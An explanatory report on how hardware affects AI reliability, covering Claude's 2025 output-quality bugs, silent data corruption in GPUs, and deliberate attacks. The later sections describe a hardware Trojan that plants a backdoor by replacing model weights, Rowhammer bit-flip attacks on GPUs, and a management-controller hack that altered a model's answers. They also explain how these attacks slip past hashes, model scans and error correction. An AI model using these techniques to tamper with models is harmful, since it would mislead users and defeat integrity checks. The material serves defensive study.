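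The routing also made the complaints contradictory, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. Some people had consistently poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the stray characters and the missing token came from TPU servers. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services encountered neither problem.

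The missing token took the most work to trace. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token, even when they set Claude to choose that token every time. They added a workaround. By August 2025, they had traced the problem to the compiler's use of 32-bit arithmetic, which is native to part of the TPU and therefore faster. They corrected the arithmetic and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding the faulty sorting routine. Creel would call the workaround a kludge, a local fix that makes a program work without any principled reason. She thinks kludges threaten functional transparency because people lose track of which algorithm the program actually carries out.

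Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the sorting error. It gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors, which pointed to the TPU version of the routine. They had first seen the fault in a small model, Haiku 3.5, and user complaints later led them to suspect Opus 3 too. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, added Opus 3 on 12 September, ten minutes before the company announced that it had found the root causes. The engineers never reproduced the fault in a third model, Sonnet 4, so it remains unclear whether the fault affected that model, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

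The engineers had the weights and the code from the start. They lacked run transparency, meaning they did not know which server had produced a response that a user complained about, how the compiler had translated the program for that server, or what the user had typed. Some of this was deliberate, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not reported. A detailed record of every run would make faults easier to find, but it would also include what people ask the chatbot.

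This account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check it against the server records. The company also had a reason to blame bugs, since some users might otherwise suspect it of weakening the model to save money, which it denies. However, the account is specific about errors that embarrass the company, and the compiler's engineers at Google could test the claim about the sorting fault themselves.

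Similar complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time with a cause further removed from the hardware. Anthropic traced them to three changes in Claude Code that affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to make answers faster, then reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April it also added an instruction to make Claude less wordy, which it withdrew four days later after finding that it hurt code quality.

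The remaining fault shows that a correct model can give poor answers when its input is incomplete. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a change meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive even though its weights and the chips were working correctly.

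Anthropic's tests missed these faults too. According to InfoQ (2026), employees were using different versions of the program from those the public used, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by a change in instructions. Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 session files from her own records and concluded that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to changing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she claimed, but the symptoms match closely. She could establish this much about the runs without knowing anything about the hardware.

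The two episodes looked much alike to users, who could not have told from the answers alone whether a compiler or a line of instructions was at fault. They also help show how much explaining a model depends on knowing its hardware. A researcher can study the weights on any working machine to learn why Claude generally prefers one answer to another, but explaining one particular answer requires evidence about that run, and hardware is only part of that evidence. Even for the compiler fault, the engineers needed to know which number formats the TPU uses and how its results compared with another processor's, but did not need to see its circuits.

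### Why chips are opaque

Even experts can find it hard to explain a fault in the chip. In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the technical skill to read them, and the mathematics of a trained model does not match the way humans reason. *Expanding Explainability* (Speith, Speith and colleagues, 2023) applies all three to chips.

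Almost everyone lacks the skill to understand the hardware. Companies also keep their designs secret, and governments add to the secrecy by demanding openness about foreign hardware while trying to keep others from examining their own. The manufacturing process is also hard to follow from outside. An advanced chip can require up to 1,500 processing steps and more than six months to design and make, and a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

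For the mismatch with human reasoning, Speith and colleagues point to the synthesis software, whose plan for a complex circuit differs from run to run and contains details that no person chose. The comparison with machine learning is helpful but limited, because engineers can check even a strange-looking plan against a written description of what the circuit should do. Nobody has such a description for the weights of a language model. Its developers know how they trained it and how well it scores on tests, but they never wrote down the rules by which it answers.

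Creel leaves secrecy and lack of skill out of her analysis because she is interested in what remains opaque to skilled people with full access. Much of the opacity of chips comes from those two sources. A manufacturer could reduce it considerably by publishing its designs and test results, but if a company published its model's weights, experts would still have to do most of the work of explaining them.

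### What it means to explain a system

Speith and colleagues base their case for explaining hardware on a definition that Chazette and others proposed in 2021. Under this definition, a system is explainable to a person, with respect to some aspect of it and in a given context, if and only if someone or something can give that person information that enables them to understand that aspect in that context. Speith and colleagues define *explainable hardware* by substituting a piece of hardware for the system.

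Under this definition, what counts as an explanation depends on the audience. A circuit diagram might explain a memory fault to an engineer but not to a nurse. The definition also requires the person to understand, so a manufacturer can't satisfy it just by releasing thousands of pages of documents.

Speith and colleagues conclude that a system is truly explainable only if its hardware is explainable too, since the hardware is one aspect of the system. That follows if "truly explainable" means explainable in every aspect, but this standard would also require explaining the server's cooling and power supply. Their own definition concerns one aspect at a time. A doctor using a diagnostic system may want to understand only which symptoms led to the diagnosis. If she can understand that without learning about the memory chips, the system is explainable to her in the respect she cares about.

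Their more persuasive argument is that explanations help people judge whether a system is trustworthy. Information about an unsafe chip lets a designer correct the fault and a buyer choose a different product, though it doesn't make the chip safer by itself.

### Who needs to understand a chip

Speith and colleagues' framework connects people who deal with chips to their goals and the approaches that might serve those goals. The five groups of people are designers, manufacturers, system integrators, policymakers and watchdogs, and end users. The eight goals include trust, trustworthiness, safety and security. The five approaches include open hardware, trusted manufacturing, and standards and certifications. Another is to examine a chip's low-level structure and behavior, including outside its specified operating conditions, to rule out malicious changes.

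In the version of the paper from a 2024 requirements engineering conference, Speith and colleagues tried out the framework in a survey of 18 hardware experts. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how important each goal is to each group, how applicable each approach is to each group, and how useful each approach is for each goal. With five groups, eight goals and five approaches, that makes 105 ratings per expert. The survey defined every term, and the researchers averaged the answers.

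The experts thought manufacturers had little need for explanation. A manufacturer doesn't have to understand what a circuit is for, because it can check through quality control that the finished chips work correctly. This is a little worrying for everyone else, because the manufacturer is best placed to record how a chip came to be the way it is but, in the experts' view, has little reason of its own to do so.

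The results for end users were worse. The experts thought that safety, trust and trustworthiness matter to users, but considered none of the five approaches even moderately applicable to this group. Standards and certifications scored highest, averaging 2.6 out of 5. The experts also doubted that open hardware and trusted manufacturing apply to most groups other than manufacturers, although both are part of the strategy behind the European Chips Act.

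An average from 18 people is imprecise. If their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error around 2.6 would be about half a point either way, so a larger group of experts might well have put certifications at the middle of the scale. The bigger weakness is that the experts were answering on behalf of users, which Speith and colleagues acknowledge may affect their findings about both users and regulation. An engineer who knows how little a certificate covers may rate it lower than a user who only wants to know whether somebody competent has tested the chip.

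Some of the same researchers have since asked users directly. Speith, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Make the Voodoo Box Go Bleep Bloop*, surveyed 250 people in the United States, nearly all of them without practical experience of hardware. About three quarters said that they would like to know more about microchips, although the paper's abstract describes this wish as unanimous. Each participant considered chips in five settings, such as a pacemaker, an aeroplane's steering and a car's entertainment system, and rated the importance of five kinds of information:

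| Information about the chip | Average importance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| what it does | 3.60 |
| how someone approved it for use | 3.56 |
| how it interacts with the rest of the system | 3.51 |
| who made it | 3.25 |
| how they made it | 3.25 |

The high rating for approval fits the experts' view that standards and certifications are the best starting point for users. People also wanted more information when more was at stake. They rated every kind of information roughly one point higher for a pacemaker than for the entertainment system.

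The survey fills only part of the gap left by the 18 experts. It records what users want to know, but it did not test whether a certificate or an open design would help them understand a chip. Participants were mostly under 45 and unusually interested in technology, and it is easy to tell a researcher that information is important. Only nine people mentioned security or privacy when asked what came to mind about microchips, yet participants rated security above every other goal once the survey brought it up. They were less interested in who made a chip, but that doesn't make the question unimportant. A user worried about a hardware Trojan would have good reason to ask it, and most participants may never have heard of one.

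### Whether a transparent chip explains the model

If a manufacturer published everything about an accelerator and every customer could confirm that the finished chip matched the design, customers would know exactly how the chip multiplies two numbers. But a language model with eight billion weights needs roughly sixteen billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person checking one operation per second nonstop would need about 500 years to confirm that the arithmetic for that token was right, and still might not know why the model produced it.

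The Volkswagen diesel scandal, one of the examples Speith and colleagues use, illustrates the same limit. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced the pollution until the test ended. An investigator who verified the car's chips would have found them working as designed, because the cheating was in the software. To discover the deception, she would have had to examine the software or measure the exhaust on the road.

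Knowledge of the hardware helps rule out competing explanations. An engineer who saw Claude put a Thai greeting into an English answer might have looked for the cause in its training data, but she can stop once she knows that the servers were misconfigured. Hardware knowledge can also explain how an error occurred. For example, two operations identified different tokens as the most probable because the TPU is designed for 32-bit arithmetic. This explains why the machine departed from the model, but not why the model assigned a particular token the highest probability.

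Tools for explaining models may be more useful when applied to hardware. Speith and colleagues suggest that designers could adapt LIME to chips by varying a chip's inputs and building a simple model of how its outputs respond. Researchers already do something similar when they use carefully chosen inputs to infer the undocumented rounding rules of NVIDIA's arithmetic units.

To explain a model, researchers have to examine what it learned. Creel describes how Google researchers investigated an image classifier by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the picture toward whatever the network recognised as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, and the researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training pictures had someone holding it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it reveals something about the training data, although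 the run in question is the training run, perhaps on different chips from those that later classified the pictures. A complete description of either set of chips would not have shown that the network associated dumbbells with arms. To correct this, engineers would probably have to retrain the network with pictures of dumbbells that nobody is holding.

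## Chips that compute wrongly without signalling an error

Anthropic traced the faults that degraded Claude in 2025 to software and configuration, and fixed them by changing both. A chip can also miscalculate while running correct software. If nothing signals the error, the result is silent data corruption.

### How a circuit gets a sum wrong

A processor works in steps set by a clock. During each step, signals pass through a chain of tiny switches, and at the end the chip stores whatever values have arrived. A manufacturing defect can leave a wire permanently at 0 or 1, while wear acts more gradually. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the data centers of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in *SDCs in the Wild*. The vendor's analysis suggested that repeated heavy computation had slowly changed the circuits' electrical resistance. Higher resistance delays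 a signal, which may then arrive after the chip has stored the old value.

A circuit whose signals barely arrive in time may fail only when the chip is hot, when the voltage dips or when it receives certain numbers. For example, adding 1 to 7 in binary turns 0111 into 1000, and in a simple adder a carry has to travel from the rightmost digit to the leftmost. If the carry arrives too late, the leftmost digit stays 0 and the chip stores 0000, which is 0 instead of 8. Adding 1 to 8 changes only the last digit, so the same circuit still gets 9.

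Some errors are transient, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray in a healthy chip. Others come from a permanent fault, but *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that even these faults may cause errors only occasionally, depending on the workload, temperature and voltage.

Error-correcting memory offers little protection against calculation errors because its spare bits protect only data that is already stored. The most common codes correct one flipped bit and detect two, but may miss three or more. If a faulty multiplier computes 6 × 7 as 41, the memory calculates the spare bits from 41 and later confirms that 41 is intact. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that these codes can't detect errors made during computation or on unprotected communication paths. The codes also can't detect faults in the control logic, the circuits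 that decide which calculation runs and where its result goes. If the control logic skips a calculation, the memory keeps its old value and the codes detect no error.

Other warning signs may be missing too. On ByteDance's defective GPUs, the number of memory errors was unrelated to the corruption, and Zheng and colleagues found that clock speeds, temperatures and status registers looked the same as on healthy ones.

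Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, give the definitions that the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, uses for the outcomes of a fault:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| benign | the program's output is still correct |
| corrected | the hardware detects the error and repairs it |
| detected but unrecoverable | the hardware signals an error but can't repair the output |
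| silent | the output is wrong and the hardware gives no signal |

The same fault can have different outcomes at different times. A wire stuck at 0 is harmless whenever it should have carried a 0. A silent error can also cause a visible failure later. In one ByteDance case, a GPU corrupted a table that assigned pieces of text to parts of a model, and the program crashed several lines later because two sizes no longer matched. The code that crashed was correct, but the error message made the problem look like a software bug. Zheng and colleagues say that finding the cause in such cases can take days or weeks, because people usually suspect the hardware only after ruling out everything else.

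### How often it happens

Google's "Cores that don't count" and Meta's "Silent data corruptions at scale", both published in 2021, were early reports of silent corruption in the companies' data centers. Both concerned ordinary processors; GPUs became the main worry later, with large language models. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites them as evidence that the errors came from defects in particular devices and appeared at certain temperatures or levels of use.

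A large training run uses so many chips for so long that even a rare defect is likely to turn up. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions (1.4% of the total) to silent corruption, an average of one every nine days, compared with 72 to uncorrectable memory errors. Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

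Meta's figure counts only corruption that interrupted training and was traced to its source. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance has used to look for the rest. It checks selected calculations during training and confirms suspected errors when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose errors were in a part of the calculation that the system didn't cover, and Lei and colleagues accept that they may have missed others.

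Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is one per 1.9 million. On 10,000 GPUs, that would mean one about every eight days, which is close to Meta's and Google's figures even though the companies counted differently. A hospital with eight GPUs would have one every 28 years on average. But this average is a poor guide for any particular hospital, because the incidents came from a few bad devices. On those GPUs, errors were seconds to days apart.

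Testing GPUs before deployment catches some of the defective ones. Among ByteDance's confirmed cases, 25% appeared in tests before deployment, another 25% in the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. A factory certificate therefore can't rule out a fault that develops with wear. Some faults are also hard to trigger. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had exposed each defective GPU, some GPUs failed every time, but others failed as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. A GPU that fails that rarely would have a 97% chance of passing three million test runs.

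Zheng and colleagues estimate that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. In the study by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines, while ByteDance's system caught all eight. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor, because ByteDance had screened out the faults that such tests find easily before the machines were used. The result still shows that a GPU can pass a careful inspection and then corrupt a training run.

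These fleet reports are the best evidence of how often such errors occur in practice, but they seldom identify the broken circuit. Monitoring a chip closely can also change how it fails. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the work. To trace a fault from one wire to the final output, researchers have to introduce the fault themselves.

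### What the wrong numbers look like

Tung and colleagues, from NVIDIA, Duke University and the University of Rochester, simulated permanent faults in a data-center GPU. They cut its circuit plan down to two processing blocks and simulated the reduced circuit gate by gate. In each run, they fixed one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small programs, and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. The programs performed additions, multiplications or matrix products. The runs took more than three million simulator-hours in total.

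About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 ended in a detected error or a hung program. These counts don't show how likely a real fault is to cause either outcome, because the researchers left out places in the circuit that a program's inputs could not reach. For one typical program, this reduced the candidate places from 6,925 to 1,507.

The silent runs produced about 600 million wrong values:

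| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| zero | 50.68% |
| another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |

The output memory started out full of zeros, and a fault in the control logic often stopped the calculation that should have replaced them, which would explain most of the zeros in the results. In a program that reuses its memory, the same fault might leave an old result behind instead, which would be even harder to notice. Control faults also did the most damage, often corrupting 20% to 75% of one processing block's output. Each fault in the arithmetic units corrupted fewer values, but those units take up most of the chip.

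Among the wrong values that were ordinary numbers, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit, whichever part of the chip was at fault. In an earlier study of CPUs at Alibaba, the share was between 72% and 98%. The exponent bits flipped least often, so the error that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38 is real but not typical. Experiments that flip one random bit at a time may therefore misrepresent how a defective GPU behaves.

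One limit of the simulation is that a wire stuck at 0 is a simpler fault than a signal that sometimes arrives late. Tung and colleagues argue that errors from both would spread along the same paths and so leave similar patterns. Evidence from a real GPU gives this some support. In the simulation, wrong values often appeared at regular intervals in memory, because a GPU processes numbers in groups and one bad circuit can affect the same position in each group. ByteDance's engineers also found a repeating pattern when they mapped the errors in a matrix from a defective GPU, and they traced it to one matrix unit. The simulation also can't show how often such circuits break, because the researchers broke every one on purpose.

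Software that screens only for infinity and "not a number" would miss 99% of the wrong values in these results. It could miss a smaller share of the faults, because the silent runs had 24,000 wrong values on average, and a single special value among them could be enough to reveal the fault. ByteDance's record is a better guide to how many faults are missed. Only three of its 18 incidents became visible through failures such as a "not a number" in the training results, so ordinary alarms missed about five out of six.

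### What corrupted steps do to training

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions and the program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong those predictions are. A backward pass then computes gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the loss. A wrong gradient changes the weights incorrectly, and every later step starts from those weights.

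Ma and colleagues studied this on real defective hardware, pairing each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair ran the same training in exactly the same order, so any difference had to come from the hardware. When they trained a model from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines looked the same as on the healthy ones, but the weights steadily drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift about as fast as the others'. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly pushed training onto a different path, and that the training process itself widened the gap.

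A faulty chip can change the course of training and still produce an equally good model. Ma and colleagues also gave Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, further training on sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, a healthy machine produced a model with 90.8% accuracy. Nearly all the faulty machines came within one percentage point of that, and their models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong. The loss jumped similarly on two other machines, but early enough for their models to recover.

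These experiments used real faults, but they don't show how often such a collapse would happen. The machines had already failed tests, and each model was trained entirely on a faulty one. In a large run, one faulty machine usually works alongside many healthy ones. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on defective hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

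By injecting faults artificially, researchers can choose when and where an error occurs. Altenbernd and colleagues did this in models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, each trained on a single GPU. The effects of errors in the forward pass mostly faded, while errors in the backward pass did lasting harm. With a fault about every 100 steps in two sensitive operations, the largest model's loss after 10,000 steps was 3.34, compared with 3.26 without faults. Each fault set all three models back by about 30 to 40 steps.

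Gradient clipping is a common safety measure that limits the overall size of the gradients, G. If G exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies every gradient by τ/G to bring G down to τ. If one corrupted number makes G infinite, this factor becomes zero and the program discards every gradient in the step. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that in a run across thousands of GPUs, a single faulty chip could waste a whole step's work on all of them.

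The researchers' remedy is to watch for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates, using jumps in the gradients as a further clue, and to repeat any suspicious step. This returned the loss to normal in all three models and slowed training by about 1%. They deliberately set the fault rates far above those of real data centers. When they injected faults into only one in 1,000 steps of a short run with the smallest model, the loss was no worse than without faults.

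The errors that cause the largest jumps in the loss are not always the most harmful. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of two small models, with 124 and 135 million weights. The most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much the model attends to each earlier word. These errors hardly affected the loss at first. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass often caused a bigger jump that soon faded.

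Xia and colleagues therefore compute the queries and keys twice and monitor the size of the numbers elsewhere. They also multiply all gradients by 2^15 during the backward pass and divide by the same amount before updating the weights. The scaling sets more of the leading exponent bits to 1, so a bit flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than enlarge it, and shrinking does less harm.

They tested this on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which have roughly 1 billion and 600 million weights, flipping four bits in each of 10 or 100,000 values at nearly every step. The results for the Llama model show how much worse it became at predicting new text, measured by the increase in its perplexity (lower is better):

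| Protection | Extra training time | 10 values corrupted | 100,000 values corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 4.04 | training broke down |
| screening for infinity and "not a number" | about 0% | 4.04 | 28.60 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' method | 12.10% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 1.65% | about 0 | 0.17 |

Screening for special values made no difference when ten values were wrong. With 100,000 wrong values, it prevented a breakdown but left a much worse model. The comparison between the other two methods is less certain, because Xia and colleagues tested the competing method themselves and measured more than ten times the overhead its inventors had found. Their own method also had a higher overhead on the Qwen model, where it added 6.76% to the training time.

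Both methods assume that repeating a step gives the right answer. It did in the experiments, because the researchers switched the faults off for the second attempt. ByteDance, however, traced all 18 of its incidents to GPUs with lasting defects. Repeating the work may still help, since these GPUs fail irregularly. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one of them, and only one run went wrong. But a repeated step that succeeds leaves the defective GPU in service, so the operator still has to find and remove it.

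### Faults while a model answers questions

After training, the weights stay fixed, so a brief arithmetic error can spoil the current answer but can't alter the model for the next user. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) notes that an error in one token can grow over the tokens that follow. It also warns that running chips at a lower voltage to save energy makes bit errors more likely.

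Researchers have mostly studied these errors by injecting them. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), for example, compares the vulnerability of different models and types of GPU instruction. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. Altenbernd and colleagues cite one study in which vulnerability varied with model size and another in which larger models were no more resilient. Such experiments can help an engineer decide which calculations to protect, but a hospital can't use them to work out how many of its wrong diagnoses come from faulty chips.

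The rates from Meta, Google and ByteDance don't settle that either, because they come from training. A company training a model can watch the loss, compare machines that should agree and rerun a suspicious step. A hospital usually gets one answer per patient and has nothing to check it against unless it runs the calculation twice. Errors could be even harder to notice if a GPU fails selectively. Lei and colleagues found one that made errors only when the numbers in a calculation fell within certain ranges. A hospital server with such a fault might diagnose most patients correctly but repeatedly misread one kind of scan, which doctors could easily mistake for a weakness in the model.

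## Hardware altered on purpose

A defective GPU that misreads one kind of scan does so by accident, but someone could also cause such an error deliberately. An attacker could change the chip's circuit before the hospital receives it, disturb its memory while the model is running, or take over one of the small computers that manage a server and its network traffic. These attacks need very different kinds of access, and each escapes some of the usual checks:

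| Attack | What it alters | Access it needs | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| changed circuit | the chip's logic and, through it, the weights the chip uses | the design or the factory, and later the installed device | hashes and scans of the model, ordinary accuracy tests |
| disturbed memory | bits stored in the GPU's memory | permission to run programs on the same GPU | hashes of the file, tests done before the attack |
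| management or network component | weights and code in the server's memory | a network route to the component, with some protections off | hashes of the file, much ordinary security software |

### A circuit that replaces weights

When someone tampers with an accelerator during design or manufacture, the model it will run usually doesn't exist yet. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) describe a hardware Trojan that does nothing until someone programs it, which can happen long after the chip enters use. They added it to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran the result on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

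The attack targets a model that recognises traffic signs. When the accelerator loads this model, the added circuit replaces 30 of its weights as they arrive from memory, before any calculation starts. The altered model still recognises ordinary stop signs. But if a picture of a stop sign contains a particular pattern covering 6.25% of the image, the model usually reports a right-of-way sign.

The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage appears to count only the last layer, which has about 44,000. The whole network has many millions, so the true share is far smaller.

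The pattern worked on 78% of the test images, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%. The original model had scored 97.4%, but it lost three points when standard software compressed its weights to 8 bits for the accelerator, with or without the Trojan. An engineer who noticed the drop could therefore have attributed it to compression. The Trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

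A smaller pattern makes the attack harder. Before compression, a 90% success rate required changing only 7 weights with the large pattern, but 617 with a pattern covering 1% of the image. A driver is less likely to notice a small pattern on a real street sign, but the circuit needs more memory to hold the additional replacement weights.

A hash of the model file can't reveal this attack because the file never changes. Tools that scan a model for hidden behavior examine the same clean weights, so they find nothing either. Even a hash of the copy in the server's memory would match, because the Trojan replaces the weights as they move from there to the accelerator's memory.

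Running the same compressed model in software and comparing many of its answers with the accelerator's could reveal a difference, but only if some test pictures happened to contain the pattern. Comparing the model's exact scores might work better, because the replaced weights can shift the scores for ordinary pictures too. Neither comparison would identify the pattern. Warnecke and colleagues also suggest changing the order in which the weights reach the accelerator. The Trojan would then replace the wrong weights, which would disrupt the attack but not reveal the Trojan.

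The remaining option is to examine the circuit. If the foundry added the Trojan, an inspector with a clean design could in principle find it by imaging the chip layer by layer and comparing the images with the design. If the designer or a supplier added it, the design contains the Trojan too, so the inspector has to recognise a malicious function in an unfamiliar circuit.

The attack is also hard to carry out. The attacker has to insert the circuit at the designer, a supplier or the foundry, or intercept the design files between them. Later, the attacker has to get into the installed device, extract the model, work out which weights to replace and load the replacements. With a car, this could happen during a workshop visit or over a remote connection. Warnecke and colleagues think nation-states and multinational corporations could manage it. But an attacker with that much access to a car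 could often just alter the stored model, so the Trojan is mainly useful against someone who checks the model carefully.

The experiment is good evidence that a damaging circuit can be very small, but it used an FPGA rather than a manufactured chip. The researchers could load the replacement weights by updating the FPGA's configuration, whereas a finished chip would need a hidden way to load them. They also didn't attack a language model, whose weights may be spread across several accelerators. A large model isn't necessarily safe, though, since changing five weights in software was enough to plant a similar backdoor in a face-recognition model with more than 10 million parameters in its last layer.

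### Flipping bits from the same GPU

Cloud companies sometimes let several customers take turns on one GPU. A customer who wants to sabotage another's model may then need only permission to run programs on that GPU, without access to the factory or the model file.

Memory stores each bit as an electrical charge that slowly leaks away, so the chip regularly refreshes it. Reading one row of memory many thousands of times between refreshes can drain charge from nearby rows until a bit flips. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in the memory of ordinary computers since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto were the first to produce it in the memory of a discrete GPU, NVIDIA's A6000 workstation model (*GPUHammer*, 2025). They were able to flip eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested.

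They used these flips against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. For each model and flip, they tried 50 different weights and reported the worst result. One flip in the top exponent bit reduced the accuracy of ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%. The widely repeated claim that one bit can take a model from 80% to 0.1% comes from this result. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would achieve about the same accuracy. Flips in the mantissa reduced accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

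The reported damage is the worst from 50 attempts, which took about half an hour in total. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The attack was less effective against 32-bit weights because none of the eight bit flips hit their top exponent bit.

The researchers assumed that error correction was off and that the GPU's memory software immediately reused space that a program had freed. They found no bit flips on an A100, a data-center GPU, or on an RTX 3080. A hospital would soon notice a model that is wrong 99.9% of the time, although it might blame a software bug. Hashing the weights in GPU memory after the attack would also reveal the change.

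NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). Error correction would have repaired every flip the Toronto group had found, since each affected only a single bit. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%, and it also takes up about 6% of the memory.

In April 2026, two other groups published more powerful attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which use flipped bits to corrupt the tables a GPU uses to find each program's data. A program can then access memory that belongs to someone else. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, the attackers could read and change all the main computer's memory if its IOMMU was off. This component limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and it is off by default in the computers' start-up settings.

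*GPUBreach* (2026), from the Toronto group, reports a similar attack that gains control of the whole computer even with the IOMMU on. The attack can also change the GPU code that carries out a model's calculations, so it can degrade the model less conspicuously. Hashing the weights in memory would not detect this, because the weights stay the same.

### More flips than error correction can handle

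Error correction still stopped all these attacks. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got past it by flipping far more bits. With error correction off, they flipped 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 experiment.

The error-correcting code probably covers 16 bytes at a time, and it can't repair a block with more than one flipped bit. Suppose that n flips fall at random among W blocks. There are about n²/2 pairs of flips, and each pair has a 1 in W chance of landing in the same block, so the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

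n² / (2W).

On the most vulnerable GPU, the A5000, the researchers found about 23,600 flips in each memory section of about 4.2 million blocks. The formula predicts 66 double flips per section, or about 265 in the four sections they tested. They found 306, along with two triple flips. With only two flips per section, as in 2025, the chance of a double flip was about 1 in 8 million. The expected number of double flips, which the code can't repair, grows with the square of n, so a hundred times as many flips produces about ten thousand times as many double flips.

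Lin and colleagues confirmed the danger on an A6000 with error correction on. They caused a double flip about once an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until somebody reset it. They also took control of the main computer in two ways. One used a triple flip, which got past error correction, and worked with the IOMMU on. The other used double flips and worked only with the IOMMU off. Error correction detected the double flips, but the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds afterward, long enough for a program to use the corrupted data. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes.

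NVIDIA's advice changed as a result. In August, OSG (2026), a network of research computing centers, relayed the company's guidance that error correction "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself". NVIDIA also recommends turning on the IOMMU, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, and using data-center products where security matters more. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand, which limits the value of monitoring it.

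The results so far concern one generation of workstation GPUs. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer workstation GPUs they tested or on any GPU with HBM, the stacked memory in the accelerators that run the largest models. That is reassuring for users of the big chatbots, but error correction also seemed sufficient in 2025 and was found insufficient a year later. The Toronto group expects that later work could extend its techniques to newer GPUs.

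### Through the server's back office

Data-center servers contain small computers besides the ones that run the model. A baseboard management controller lets administrators monitor and repair a server remotely, even when it is switched off. A data processing unit handles network traffic and security. Some of these components can read and write the server's memory directly, so an attacker who controls one may not need to attack the main processor.

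In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack on an NVIDIA platform. Eclypsium shared its research exclusively with CNN, whose report Scripps News carried. By remotely changing a model's weights, the company greatly raised the model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a user with chest pain got advice from a model on the tampered hardware to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and nothing alerted the user.

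This kind of tampering is more worrying than a collapse in accuracy because the answers remain plausible. A hash of the model file would still match, and the attacker might be able to falsify a second hash computed on the server.

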